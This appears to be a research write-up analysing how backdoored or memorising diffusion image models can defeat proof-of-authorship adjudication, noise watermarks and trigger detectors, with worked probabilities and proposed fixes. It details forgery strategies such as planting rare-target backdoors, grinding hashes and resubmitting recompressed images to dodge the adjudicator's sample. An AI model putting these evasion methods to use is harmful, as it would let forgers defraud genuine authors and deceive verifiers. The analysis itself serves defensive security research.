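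A prompt trigger with $c$ near 1 has the opposite weakness. The prompt backdoor in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* almost never failed, although its target was a concept, not a fixed picture. If a backdoor returned the same picture just as reliably, and Ben used it to claim that picture, nearly all of the adjudicator's comparison images would be that picture too. The estimate of $q$ would then be near one half, and the judge would reject the claim.

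### A target that appears once in a million generations

The dangerous backdoors lie between these extremes. Lee and colleagues explicitly allow for disputes over images that no model generated, so suppose Ana photographed a kite with an ordinary camera. A malicious provider makes her photograph the target for one prompt, with a target share of $2^{-20}$, about 1 in a million. Ben then varies his free random bits $r$ until his own hash gives a starting noise that leads to the photograph, which takes about a million tries on average.

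Ben submits the claim. The adjudicator regenerates his image, finds that it matches the photograph and generates 8,297 comparison images. The probability that none of them is the target is

$$(1-2^{-20})^{8297} \approx 0.992 .$$

In that case the adjudicator sees only ordinary images, so it fits the same curve as it would for a clean model. It can then certify a chance-match probability of $2^{-50}$ when the true probability is about $2^{-20}$, roughly a billion times higher.

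The table shows how the outcome depends on the target share.

| Target share | Chance that 8,297 images contain no target | Forger's average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-10}$ | 0.03% | 1,024 |
| $2^{-13}$ | 36% | 8,192 |
| $2^{-17}$ | 93.9% | 131,072 |
| $2^{-20}$ | 99.2% | 1.05 million |
| $2^{-30}$ | over 99.99% | 1.07 billion |

Lee and colleagues checked the tail directly at $2^{-17}$, but their check gives little reassurance about backdoored models. It used clean models, and even a sample of 131,072 images would miss a target that makes up $2^{-20}$ of outputs about 88% of the time.

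A provider could plausibly build such a backdoor, but an experiment would have to settle whether it works. In principle, any pattern that occurs in one starting noise out of $2^{20}$ could serve as the trigger, such as the average of 588 chosen coordinates lying at least 4.8 standard deviations above zero. This is much fainter than the published triggers, and fainter triggers made the TrojDiff attack less reliable. Noise triggers in a latent model also needed very heavy poisoning. But the provider controls the training and doesn't need a precise boundary, because a blurred one would only change $c$.

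#### The forger can search faster than the adjudicator

If Ben knows which pattern in the noise leads to the target, he can compute the hash, draw the noise and check for the pattern without generating an image. At a millisecond per try, a million tries take about 17 minutes. Generating a million images at one per second takes about 12 days. An adjudicator who doesn't know the pattern has to generate the images, and so can make far fewer tries with the same computing power.

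Even an equal number would not be enough. Suppose the forger makes $Q$ tries, the adjudicator generates $n$ images, and the adjudicator rejects the claim if a single one of them matches. The probability that the forger finds the target and the adjudicator misses it is

$$\big(1-(1-c)^Q\big)(1-c)^n .$$

A provider who knows $Q$ and $n$ can choose the target share that makes this as large as possible.

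| Adjudicator's images for each try by the forger | Forger's best chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0.008 (8,297 images against $2^{20}$ tries) | 95% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 3.5% |
| 37 | 1% |

The argument about comparable resources therefore needs an adjudicator with a large advantage. The fitted curve exists to spare the adjudicator that much sampling.

#### Seeing the target is not enough

The table assumes that the adjudicator rejects a claim after one matching image, but the curve fit doesn't guarantee this, because one unusual score among 8,297 has little influence on it. Suppose the clean scores are normal and a match lies 100 standard deviations above their mean, as it roughly would if the latent's coordinates were independent. With one target in the sample, the best-fitting shape parameter falls from 2 to about 1.15, but the fitted probability of a match is still below $2^{-250}$. With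 eight targets, that probability is about $2^{-92}$, and the claim would still pass easily.

If the match lies only 10 standard deviations above the mean, the estimate is about $2^{-64}$ with one target in the sample and about $2^{-40}$ with eight. The judge would accept the claim in the first case and reject it in the second. The judge should therefore also compare the highest scores in the sample directly with the disputed score, because a single match in a sample of this size is overwhelming evidence against a true probability of $2^{-50}$.

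Ben may also be able to predict the sample, because the adjudicator's random numbers come from a hash of the case's inputs, which he knows. He can run the adjudication in private and, if a target would appear, resubmit a slightly recompressed copy of the disputed image, which changes the hash and so the whole sample. At a target share of $2^{-13}$, he would need about three attempts on average to get a sample with no targets. At $2^{-10}$ he would need about 3,300, which is still practical if he can recognise the trigger in the noise. An easy fix is to mix in a public random number that nobody can know until after Ben has filed his claim.

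### Why the theorem and the tail assumption survive

None of this contradicts the theorem that limits a forger to a success probability of about $Q \cdot p_r$. The proof refers to an ideal adjudicator who knows the true probability of an equally good match and accepts a forger's claim only if that probability is at most the threshold $p_r$. In the example the true probability is about $2^{-20}$, so an ideal adjudicator with a threshold of $2^{-50}$ would reject Ben's claim. The real adjudicator accepts it because its estimate of the probability is wrong. With a threshold of $2^{-20}$ and a million tries, the theorem's bound is about 1, so it doesn't rule out a successful forgery.

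The backdoor doesn't have to violate A2 either. If the latents are bounded, which Lee and colleagues expect in most autoencoders and could enforce by clipping, their coordinates are sub-Gaussian whatever the backdoor does, so the scores stay sub-exponential. The claim in the earlier version of the paper, that scores are no longer sub-exponential if a backdoor makes repeated pictures common enough, is therefore wrong for bounded latents. Probability can be concentrated far from the centre and the tail can still be light, because the tail bound only has to hold with some constant.

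A backdoor may not change even the measured constant. A target value $y$ contributes $e^{y^2/K^2}$ to the average that defines a coordinate's ψ₂ norm $K$. This contribution stays below the average's limit of 2 whenever $|y|$ is below about $0.83K$. For the measured norm of 12.17, that threshold is about 10.1, almost two standard deviations of a raw latent. A target whose coordinates all stay within that range cannot raise the norm, even if every starting noise leads to it. The tail bound based on this norm also remains true, but it was already too weak to exclude a match.

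The constants do fail in the sharper bound, which assumes that coordinates far apart in the latent are almost independent. The paper measures dependence by the largest possible value of

$$|P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A)P(B)| ,$$

where $A$ is an event about coordinates up to some position and $B$ is an event about coordinates at least $n$ positions later. This value has to be at most $e^{-2\kappa n}$ for some constant $\kappa > 0$. Now let $A$ and $B$ be the events that their respective coordinates match the target. Ignoring chance matches, each has probability $c$, and they always occur together, so the difference is $c - c^2$, or practically $c$. It doesn't shrink with distance. At a gap of 8,000 coordinates and a target share of $2^{-20}$, $\kappa$ can be at most about 0.0009. Such a small constant would probably cancel most or all of the sharper bound's advantage.

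The extrapolation fails because the backdoored model's scores have a second, tiny peak near the match, which the fitted curve cannot represent.

### What it costs to do without the curve

The fallback avoids this problem by assuming nothing about the scores' distribution. The adjudicator generates $n$ independent images and counts how many score at least as high as the disputed one. If the true probability is $q$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-q)^n$. To conclude with confidence $1-\delta$ that $q$ lies below some bound $b$, the adjudicator needs to see no match in

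$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{b}$$

images. For 99.9% confidence, the numerator is 6.9.

| Bound on the chance-match probability | Images needed | Time at one image per second |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-10}$ | 7,074 | 2 hours |
| $2^{-20}$ | 7.2 million | 84 days |
| $2^{-30}$ | 7.4 billion | 235 years |
| $2^{-50}$ | 7.8 quadrillion | 246 million years |

In Ben's case, 7.2 million images would contain about seven copies of the photograph on average, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.1%. A hundred machines could generate that many images in less than a day, so this is realistic for a valuable dispute.

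However, a bound of $2^{-20}$ is weak evidence against a forger who can make a million tries. Under the theorem, limiting that forger's chance of success to one in a million requires a threshold of $2^{-40}$. The fallback would then need about 7.6 trillion images, which would take one machine 240,000 years. It can rule out common targets with a reasonable amount of computation, but it can't replace the strong certificates that made the scheme attractive.

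### Honest authors with a collapsed prompt

A target that appears often makes forgery harder but can also harm honest authors. Suppose Ana generates a picture with a prompt that contains a trigger she doesn't know about. Almost every seed gives nearly the same picture, so the adjudicator finds many matches and won't certify her claim. A malicious provider could do this to a popular prompt.

Small differences between the pictures might still support Ana's claim, since a latent scores slightly higher against itself than against a near-duplicate. If each picture differed from the common one by independent amounts of about 0.5 per coordinate, Ana's copy would score about 0.25 higher than the average duplicate. That lead is roughly 12 standard deviations, enough for a strong certificate if the scores follow a normal distribution. But correlations that increased the standard deviation tenfold would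 reduce the lead to about one standard deviation.

Ana can easily protect herself against a target share near 1 by generating a few images from fresh seeds before she publishes. A rare target is harder to notice, but she is unlikely to hit it by accident. If she did, she could receive the same kind of inflated certificate as Ben. If two people held certificates of $2^{-50}$ for the same generated picture under different identifiers, that would be strong evidence of a problem with the model or the seeds.

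Rewording a collapsed prompt may not make its images more varied. Huang and colleagues asked GPT to rewrite the collapsed prompts they use to identify Stable Diffusion 1.4. The images remained unusually similar across seeds, with a p-value of about $10^{-15}$ compared with $10^{-20}$ for the original wording. The similarity also persisted after the removal of 30% of the weights in the model's main network. These were natural prompts on a clean model, so the problem can occur without an attacker.

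### Memorised pictures have the same effect

Lee and colleagues name memorisation as another possible cause of failure. A model that has memorised a training image can return a near-copy of it for the right prompt, so the image acts like a backdoor target even though nobody planted it.

The problem affects the model on which they tested their scheme. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) uses a public set of 219 memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) also examined a list of 219 memorised prompts, for the closely related Stable Diffusion 2, and generated eight images for each. It compared these images, and images generated from 300 ordinary captions, with candidate training images. The median similarity was 0.72 for the memorised prompts and 0.09 for the ordinary captions, none of which exceeded 0.16. At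 the 5% significance level, the test flagged 189 of 197 prompts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues found in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) that the starting noise can have almost no effect on the image generated from a memorised prompt. *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (2024) suggests that this is due to classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that exaggerates the prompt's effect on each denoising step. In its account, memorised prompts have a funnel-shaped region in which guidance pulls different starting noises towards the same training image. That image's target share is then the fraction of starting noises that end up at it.

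When that share is near 1, the adjudicator will see the repeated image and reject the claim, rightly, because the picture is a copy of someone else's work. Collapse also varies in degree. *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) studied prompts in which one concept crowds out another. These prompts fell between memorised and balanced ones on a measure of how strongly the prompt steers the first denoising step.

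#### Memories too rare for ordinary sampling

Searches for memorised images have mostly looked for ones the model produces often. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues generated 500 images for each of 350,000 prompts whose training images had many duplicates. They flagged a prompt if at least 10 of its 500 images were nearly identical, and confirmed 109 near-copies of training images. This method suits target shares of about 2% or more, since a picture with a share of 1 in 10,000 would almost never appear ten times in 500 images. An adjudicator with 8,297 images would easily notice any memorised image common enough for this search to find.

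Carlini and colleagues' experiment with small models gives some evidence about rarer outputs. They trained 16 models on halves of CIFAR-10, generated $2^{16}$ images from each and found copies of 1,280 different training images. These models denoise pixels and take no text prompt. If copies of a training image make up $2^{-16}$ of a model's outputs, one would appear, on average, in $2^{16}$ generated images, but a sample of 8,297 would miss it 88% of the time.

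Some memorised images may appear in outputs even more rarely. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Verma, Dileep and colleagues, 2026) describes "latent memorization", in which a model has formed a structure around individual training images but ordinary generation doesn't yet produce copies. The paper tests for this with *cyclic denoising*, which repeatedly adds some noise to a generated image and denoises it, giving the image many chances to reach the region around a memorised picture. In one model of faces, 0.1% of ordinary outputs were copies, but after 500 cycles the share was above 30%. Cycling also recovered training images from models whose ordinary outputs contained no copies.

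The face models were small and trained on at most 4,096 greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels, so the numbers don't carry over directly to Stable Diffusion. However, Verma and colleagues did recover training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, starting from outputs that were not copies. Cycling can also settle on pictures that match no single training image, so a picture that stays stable under cycling wasn't necessarily memorised.

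These natural targets would be harder for a forger to exploit than a planted one. Ben would have to know which training picture a prompt can produce, and without a known pattern in the noise he would have to generate an image for every try. At a share of $2^{-20}$, a single claim would take about 12 days of generation on one machine, which is slow but feasible.

#### Collapse on demand

A claimant can also make a clean model collapse without changing its weights. Huang and colleagues start from a prompt's embedding and adjust it until different starting noises lead to similar latents after the first few denoising steps. This takes about 25 seconds per embedding. In principle, a claimant could submit such an embedding to the authorship scheme, because a claim contains an embedding, which need not correspond to any readable prompt.

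The embeddings in this experiment are optimised to produce consistent pictures across seeds, so an adjudicator using the same embedding would notice the repetition. A forger would need an embedding that produces a chosen picture for perhaps one starting noise in a million and varied pictures otherwise. That is much harder to optimise for, and Huang and colleagues don't attempt it. A judge could sensibly require the claimant to supply the prompt's text, from which the adjudicator would compute the embedding. This would block handcrafted embeddings but not memorised prompts or a backdoor in the model itself.

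## Which other checks on generated images depend on Gaussian statistics?

Proof of authorship compares a disputed image with fresh outputs of the model, so a backdoored model can distort the comparison. Several other checks also use the Gaussian starting noise but get their randomness from elsewhere, usually a secret key, so false matches stay rare even if the model is backdoored. However, the checks may then miss genuine images.

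Most of these checks are watermarks in the starting noise. The provider chooses noise that carries a hidden message, generates the picture as usual, and later recovers the noise from the picture to read the message.

### Signs as coin flips

A standard normal number is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its sign is independent of its size. A provider can therefore choose the signs and draw the sizes at random. As long as the signs look like fair coin flips, the result looks like ordinary noise.

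*Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) hides 256 bits in this way. The starting noise has 16,384 coordinates, enough for 64 copies of each bit. A stream cipher encrypts the copies by combining them with pseudorandom bits generated from a secret key, and each encrypted bit sets the sign of one coordinate. To read the watermark, Yang and colleagues recover the noise from the image with an empty prompt, decrypt the signs of its coordinates, and take the majority value among the 64 copies of each bit.

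The null hypothesis is that the picture has nothing to do with the key. Each of the 256 bits then matches the watermark with probability ½, and the number of matches $M$ follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(M \ge m) = \frac{1}{2^{256}} \sum_{i=m}^{256} \binom{256}{i} .$$

The average is 128 matches, with a standard deviation of 8. The probability of at least 167 matches is $6.2 \times 10^{-7}$ (about 1 in 1.6 million). This is the lowest threshold that keeps the rate below one in a million. If the provider gives each of a million users a different watermark and compares the picture with all of them, the threshold must rise to 184 for the same overall rate.

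These coin flips come from the key, not the picture. Suppose the noise recovered from the kite picture has mostly positive signs where there was sky. Decryption flips a pseudorandom half of the signs, so the decrypted bits still look like fair coin flips. The Stable Signature watermark had no such step, and its bits were biased until Fernandez and colleagues corrected the bias.

Yang and colleagues checked the formula on 50,000 photographs and measured false-positive rates close to those predicted. A sample of that size can't confirm a rate of one in a million, so the cipher is a better reason to trust the formula. One small flaw is that the published rule turns every tied vote into a 0, and about 10% of votes among 64 random copies end in a tie. For a fixed watermark with 112 ones instead of 128, this more than doubles the false-positive rate at the threshold of 167. Choosing the watermark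 at random removes the effect on average.

The guarantee is also an average over keys. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026) makes a similar point about the noise, whose distribution such a scheme preserves on average over the key. If a broken encoder returned the same latent for thousands of pictures, the chance that they pass would still be $6.2 \times 10^{-7}$ over the choice of key, but with a single key either all of them would pass or none would.

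### A code in place of repeated bits

Gaussian Shading needs a fresh cipher stream for every image, because otherwise the same sign pattern recurs and an observer with many images can detect it. The pseudorandom-code watermark, which Gunn, Zhao and Song proposed in 2024, works with one fixed key. Lee and Chang (2026) describe the method in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*. The provider draws Gaussian noise and replaces its signs with a codeword from an error-correcting code. Without the key, nobody with realistic computing power can tell the codewords from random strings, even after seeing many of them. The detector recovers the noise and tries to decode its signs.

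The key includes a secret list of parity checks. Each check names a few positions at which the underlying codeword has an even number of ones. Under the null hypothesis, the recovered signs are unrelated to the key and pass a check about half the time. If noise recovery flips each sign independently with probability $p$, a codeword passes a check on $t$ positions with probability

$$\tfrac12\left(1 + (1-2p)^t\right).$$

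A parity check on three positions still holds 67% of the time when 15% of the signs are wrong, 56% at 25% and only 51% at 35%. At 35%, a single copy of a bit in Gaussian Shading would still be right 65% of the time, so parity checks are more sensitive to poor noise recovery. *Gaussian Shading++* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the pseudorandom-code watermark was strongly robust only if noise recovery used the same guidance scale as generation. This scale is the strength of classifier-free guidance. Users often choose it, and the verifier usually doesn't know it.

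The false-positive argument also requires combining the codeword with a secret random string. Otherwise, a string of zeros passes every parity check whatever the key. A faulty encoder could cause this false positive by producing a latent whose recovered signs are all the same.

### A pattern in the frequencies

*Tree-Rings Watermarks* (2023) puts a pattern of concentric rings into the Fourier transform of the starting noise, which represents the noise as a sum of waves. The detector transforms the recovered noise, measures its distance from the ring pattern and accepts the image as watermarked if the distance is small enough.

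A textbook null hypothesis would be that the noise recovered from an unmarked image is white Gaussian noise, with independent coordinates of equal variance. Its Fourier coefficients would then also be Gaussian, and the squared distance, suitably scaled, would follow a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which describes a sum of squared Gaussians whose means need not be zero.

Here the model does affect the false-positive rate. Suppose the pattern and the recovered noise both have variance 1 at the marked frequencies. The average squared distance per frequency is then 2 for an unmarked image and close to 0 for a perfectly recovered watermark. If the recovered noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average for an unmarked image falls to 1.25. This could happen on clean models, since most of the ones Staniszewski and colleagues tested had a similarly low spread in smooth regions. The detector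 therefore has to estimate the spread from the image or calibrate its threshold on unmarked images. A backdoor could make that calibration wrong for triggered images.

Tree-Ring's detection rate also depends heavily on how an image has been altered. With thresholds set for a false-positive rate of one in a million, Yang and colleagues detected the watermark in every unaltered image from Stable Diffusion 2.1, but in only 7.7% after adding Gaussian noise and 9.2% after brightening. Gaussian Shading's rates after the same changes were 99.5% and 97.9%. Tree-Ring's fixed pattern also changes the distribution of the starting noise, which Lee and colleagues warn makes the watermark detectable by outsiders.

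### Comparing the seed with the image

*NoisePrints* neither changes the starting noise nor recovers it. The person who claims a picture supplies the seed, and the verifier regenerates the noise $\varepsilon$, encodes the picture into a latent $z$ and computes their cosine similarity:

$$\phi = \frac{z \cdot \varepsilon}{\|z\|\,\|\varepsilon\|} .$$

This works because a generated picture keeps a surprisingly strong imprint of its noise. The null hypothesis is that the noise and the latent are independent. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so the similarity then compares a fixed direction with a random one in $d$ dimensions, and

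$$P(\phi \ge \tau) = \tfrac12\, I_{1-\tau^2}\!\left(\tfrac{d-1}{2}, \tfrac12\right) \le e^{-(d-1)\tau^2/2},$$

where $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function. The table gives the thresholds for a false-positive rate of $2^{-128}$ and the scores of genuine images. Flux.1-dev is a newer and larger image generator.

| Model | Latent coordinates | Threshold | Average genuine score | Genuine images accepted |
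|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 16,384 | 0.102 | 0.482 | 100% |
| SDXL | 65,536 | 0.051 | 0.431 | 99% |
| Flux.1-dev | 262,144 | 0.026 | 0.202 | 99% |

The formula holds however the latents are distributed, even if they are skewed, correlated, heavy-tailed or from a backdoored model, as long as the noise is independent of them. In proof of authorship, by contrast, the adjudicator has to estimate the tail of the model's own output distribution.

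In practice, an implementation that uses PyTorch's CPU generator can't get below $2^{-32}$, the same limit as in proof of authorship.

A claimant can also break the independence deliberately. *NoisePrints* acknowledges that someone could add a pattern to a real photograph to imitate a correlation with chosen noise. If two people both pass the test, the verifier therefore checks each person's seed against the other's picture. If someone added a pattern to Ana's generated picture, the forger's seed would fail on her original, while her seed would normally still match the altered copy. But if her original is a photograph, she has no seed, so this procedure can't help her.

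A true claim of authorship can also fail the test. A prompt for a minimalistic company logo produced large uniform areas, and the score fell below the threshold on two of the three models tested. The correlation is stronger in textured foregrounds than in smooth backgrounds, so a small kite in a clear sky might also score poorly. If a backdoor returned one fixed picture regardless of the noise, the image would carry no imprint of the noise, and the real author would have no evidence.

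### False matches and missed watermarks

A backdoor can interfere with a check only through the parts of the model that the check uses. All four checks use the encoder, and the three watermarks also use the denoiser to recover the noise.

| Check | Null hypothesis | Source of randomness | Model parts used for verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Shading | Picture unrelated to the key | Cipher key | Encoder and denoiser |
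| Pseudorandom code | Picture unrelated to the key | Code key | Encoder and denoiser |
| Tree-Ring | Recovered noise is white Gaussian | Recovered noise | Encoder and denoiser |
| *NoisePrints* | Starting noise unrelated to the latent | Noise from the seed | Encoder |

Suppose a supplier builds a backdoor into a model, and the provider then draws a secret Gaussian Shading key. The supplier doesn't know the key, so the pseudorandom bits are independent of whatever the backdoored encoder and denoiser produce from an unmarked picture. The probability of at least 167 matches is still $6.2 \times 10^{-7}$.

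The detection rate has no such protection, because a backdoor can disrupt generation, encoding or noise recovery, and the watermark has to survive all three. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models* that a backdoored encoder can defeat watermark detection while the overall distribution of the latents looks normal. A Gaussian-looking distribution is weak evidence that a watermark is intact, since noise without a watermark is Gaussian too.

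The low false-positive rates also don't apply to pictures made from watermarked ones. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that noise recovery requires no secret. A forger can recover the noise from one watermarked picture, then produce a picture with a valid watermark by either generating a new one from that noise or adjusting an existing photograph until its recovered noise is similar. *PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) tested the second method on detectors calibrated to a 1% false-positive rate, and they accepted all the Gaussian Shading forgeries and 95% of the Tree-Ring ones. Somebody who had seen watermarked pictures could also build the same dependence on watermarked noise into a backdoored encoder.

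Wang and colleagues respond by storing a summary of the picture's content in the sizes of the starting noise values, which sign-based watermarks don't use. If the summary doesn't match the picture, the detector reports a forgery. In one set of tests, it accepted at least 99% of genuine pictures and at most 1.8% of new pictures generated from stolen noise. The detector still relies on the encoder and noise recovery to read the summary, so a backdoor could damage the summary too.

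### What these schemes assume about recovery errors

The simplest assumption is that noise recovery adds independent Gaussian errors to the original noise. In *Gaussian Shading++*, Yang and colleagues model the whole process of generation and recovery this way. The assumption tells the detector how much to trust each sign. If the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the recovered value is $v$, the probability that the original value was positive is

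$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{v}{\sigma\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a recovered value of 0.1 gives a probability of 57%, and a value of 1 gives 96%. The detector can therefore give large values more weight than small ones. Over all coordinates, errors of this size flip a share $\arctan(\sigma)/\pi$ of the signs, or about 15%.

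Real recovery errors are larger in smooth regions, where the computed probabilities can be overconfident. This makes genuine watermarks harder to read, but the key keeps false matches rare.

#### Measured errors in PP-Mark

Ko and Kim state a weaker assumption and test it. PP-Mark shifts a standard normal number by +4 or −4, following a sign pattern derived from a secret key, and then divides by $\sqrt{17}$ to bring the variance back to 1. The result isn't Gaussian, because nearly all the marked values lie close to +0.97 or −0.97, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 around each. The detector multiplies 1,000 recovered values by their expected signs, adds them up, divides by $\sqrt{1000}$ and takes the absolute value.

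For an image unrelated to the pattern, the score should follow the distribution of the absolute value of a standard normal variable. A 1% false-positive rate would then require a threshold of 2.58. Ko and Kim calibrated their threshold on clean images and got 2.47, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.96 rather than 1. They also tried 10,000 random patterns on each of 100 images, and the highest score per image averaged 3.88. The largest of 10,000 absolute values from a normal distribution with that standard deviation would average about 3.9, so the normal approximation seems to hold for events as rare as roughly 1 in 10,000.

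The same experiment shows that anyone who can choose the pattern can pass the test. PP-Mark therefore has a stricter mode that uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the pattern comes from the producer's key without revealing the key. The proof doesn't rerun the diffusion model or check the encoder.

Recovery errors are assumed to average about zero and to be at most moderately correlated with the sign pattern. Ko and Kim measured the average error and the correlation on 100 watermarked images per model.

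| | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | +0.011 | −0.022 |
| Standard deviation of the errors | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Average correlation with the signs | −0.30 | −0.54 |
| Score expected with perfect recovery | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| Average measured score | 25.7 | 13.6 |

The correlation was negative in every image, so recovery weakened the watermark. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the errors opposed the signs by an average of about 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. This lowers the marked values from 0.97 to 0.82 and the expected score to 25.9, almost exactly the measured average. The same calculation for SDXL gives 23.2, far above the measured 13.6. Even a correlation of −1 would leave a score of 16.8, so errors of the reported size can't explain the SDXL score. The errors and the scores may come from different recovery settings, or the errors may be larger at the positions that PP-Mark samples.

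Both measured averages are more than five times the threshold, so PP-Mark has a comfortable margin on clean models. However, a zero average error is a weak requirement because the signs also average about zero, so errors could cancel the whole watermark and still average zero. The size of the errors and their correlation with the signs matter more. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the errors would need a root-mean-square size of at least 0.89 to bring the average score down to the threshold, and the measured size is 0.50. A backdoored encoder could make errors that large on triggered images, and measurements on clean images would not reveal it.

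#### White noise as a yardstick

Lee and Chang use white noise as a benchmark for deliberate attempts to remove a watermark. Their scheme multiplies the watermarked noise by a secret rotation, which mixes all the coordinates without changing the array's Euclidean length. Part of the rotation changes with every image. They prove that an attacker with realistic computing power, who may query the detector in one batch, has essentially no better chance of removing the watermark than someone who adds white noise $\sqrt2$ times as large.

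The proof relies on the hidden rotation. If someone makes a change without knowing the rotation, undoing the rotation spreads that change evenly over all directions within each half of the space. The key therefore makes structured damage resemble white noise at the detector, so the scheme doesn't require the original damage to be white.

This may also help with ordinary recovery errors, but the theorem doesn't fully apply to them because these errors depend on the starting noise, as PP-Mark's correlations show. The theorem also covers only changes of limited size in the noise. A backdoored encoder could exceed any such limit by returning a latent unrelated to the picture, and no rotation can repair that latent.

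### Learning what a certified model produces

*FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) uses neither Gaussian assumptions nor watermarks. It addresses the case where a provider passes an audit with one image generator and later quietly switches to a cheaper one. During enrolment, the auditor collects images from the certified generator and trains a network to recognise what they have in common. The auditor later uses the network to judge whether a single image is consistent with that generator.

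FARE cuts each image into square patches. The network's first layer compares each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours, which suppresses the scene and leaves the fine traces of the generation process. The main experiments train on 100,000 images from the certified generator and none from any other source. Yao and Juarez make counterexamples from these same images. Some are blurred, noisy, compressed or cropped versions, and others are patches with small changes chosen to make the network rate them as certified as strongly as possible. The counterexamples tighten the boundary around the genuine outputs. An image's score is the average over its most suspicious patches.

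The null hypothesis is that the image is a random output of the certified generator, with the agreed settings. The auditor scores another 10,000 certified images and uses the 99th percentile of their scores as the threshold. About 1% of genuine images will fail the check, whatever the shape of the score distribution. With this many calibration images, the true rate should lie between about 0.8% and 1.2%. Yao and Juarez also test limits of 0.5% and 0.1% on this rate. Detection from single images gets worse at these limits, but judging small batches together largely restores it.

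A 1% error rate is high for a busy service, since a million genuine images would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Watermarks have far lower error rates, but they don't establish that the certified model made an image. Yao and Juarez point out that a provider who controls the watermark can put it on images from another generator, so a valid watermark is evidence only that someone used the key.

FARE would probably miss a backdoor that was already in the enrolled model. Yao and Juarez assume the provider is honest during enrolment and becomes malicious only afterwards. If the certified model has a backdoor, its outputs define what counts as normal, and there is no later switch to detect. Triggered images pass through the same decoder as ordinary ones, so they probably carry similar traces. The network also learns the target as a genuine output if it appears often during enrolment, though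 the training images probably don't include a very rare target.

FARE has a better chance of detecting a backdoor if the provider enrols a clean model and later replaces it with a backdoored copy, because the strict contract forbids any change to the model. The network's ability to detect the swap depends on how much the backdoor alters the fine traces in ordinary images. A backdoor in the text encoder leaves the denoiser and the decoder unchanged, so it may alter those traces very little.

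## Can a backdoor be found by testing the noise or reconstructing the trigger?

A noise trigger works only if somebody adds it to the starting noise. A service that lets users supply their own noise can test it before generating an image. Anyone who has the model's weights can also search for a pattern that activates the backdoor. Both approaches worked well against the early attacks but poorly against later ones with less visible triggers.

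### Testing the incoming noise

The cheapest test uses a histogram. Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *DisDet*, sort all the values of an incoming noise array into 50 bins. If $p_i$ is the share of values in bin $i$ and $q_i$ is the corresponding share for clean Gaussian noise, the score is the KL divergence between the two histograms:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} .$$

Even clean noise scores slightly above zero, because histograms vary from sample to sample. Sui and colleagues therefore score many clean arrays and set the threshold at the mean score plus three standard deviations. The service rejects any array whose score reaches the threshold.

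Suppose the trigger is a plain white image, blended into the noise as in TrojDiff. Every value then has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6. With three bins instead of 50, the calculation is:

| Bin | Clean share | Triggered share | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | 16% | 1% | −0.03 |
| −1 to 1 | 68% | 83% | 0.17 |
| Above 1 | 16% | 16% | 0 |

The score is 0.14, mostly because too many values lie near the centre.

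In the CIFAR-10 experiments, clean noise scored 0.031 on average with a standard deviation of 0.012, which puts the threshold at 0.067. Noise with TrojDiff's Hello Kitty trigger averaged 0.183, and noise with BadDiffusion's glasses trigger averaged 0.269. The test detected every triggered array and rejected only about 0.2% of clean ones. It also detected every triggered array on CelebA, a collection of face photographs. The threshold there was lower, at 0.016, because CelebA arrays have four times as many values and therefore smoother histograms. Stable Diffusion 2.1's arrays have 16,384 values, which should allow a slightly lower threshold still.

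Sui and colleagues then showed that an attacker can learn a trigger that passes the test. On CIFAR-10, 99.9% of arrays with the learned trigger scored below the threshold, about the same as for clean noise. The backdoor still worked, producing the chosen picture of Mickey Mouse 99.9% of the time. When the target was a class instead of a single picture, it produced a horse 82% of the time.

The triggered arrays scored as slightly more normal than clean noise, with an average of 0.025 against 0.031. A single array provides almost no evidence of the trigger, but someone who averaged the scores of 100 arrays from one user could notice the difference, because it would be about five standard errors.

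A histogram ignores position, so it can miss a trigger that changes only a few values. Suppose a trigger adds 1 to 100 of the 16,384 values in a Stable Diffusion array. This raises the expected score by roughly 0.00003, far too little to notice. But anyone who knew which 100 values to check would find their average ten standard deviations too high.

Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, build a test on this kind of knowledge. Given an estimate $r$ of the trigger, they ask whether an array $x$ is more probable under a Gaussian centred on $r$ or under one centred on zero. When both have a standard deviation of 1, the test flags the array if

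$$x \cdot r > \tfrac12 \|r\|^2 .$$

The method classified all 50,000 sampled arrays correctly, although the estimated triggers were far from exact. For BadDiffusion, the estimates were off by about 0.37 per value. A rough estimate of the trigger is therefore enough, but the defender still needs a way to obtain one.

### Reconstructing a trigger from predicted noise

*Trigger reconstruction*, called trigger inversion in the literature, means searching for an input pattern that makes a suspect model behave as if triggered. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first such method for diffusion models.

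Trigger reconstruction looks for the trigger-shaped error that attacks such as BadDiffusion build into the network's noise prediction at every denoising step. The attacker can't leave this error out, because the ordinary sampler would not reach the target without it.

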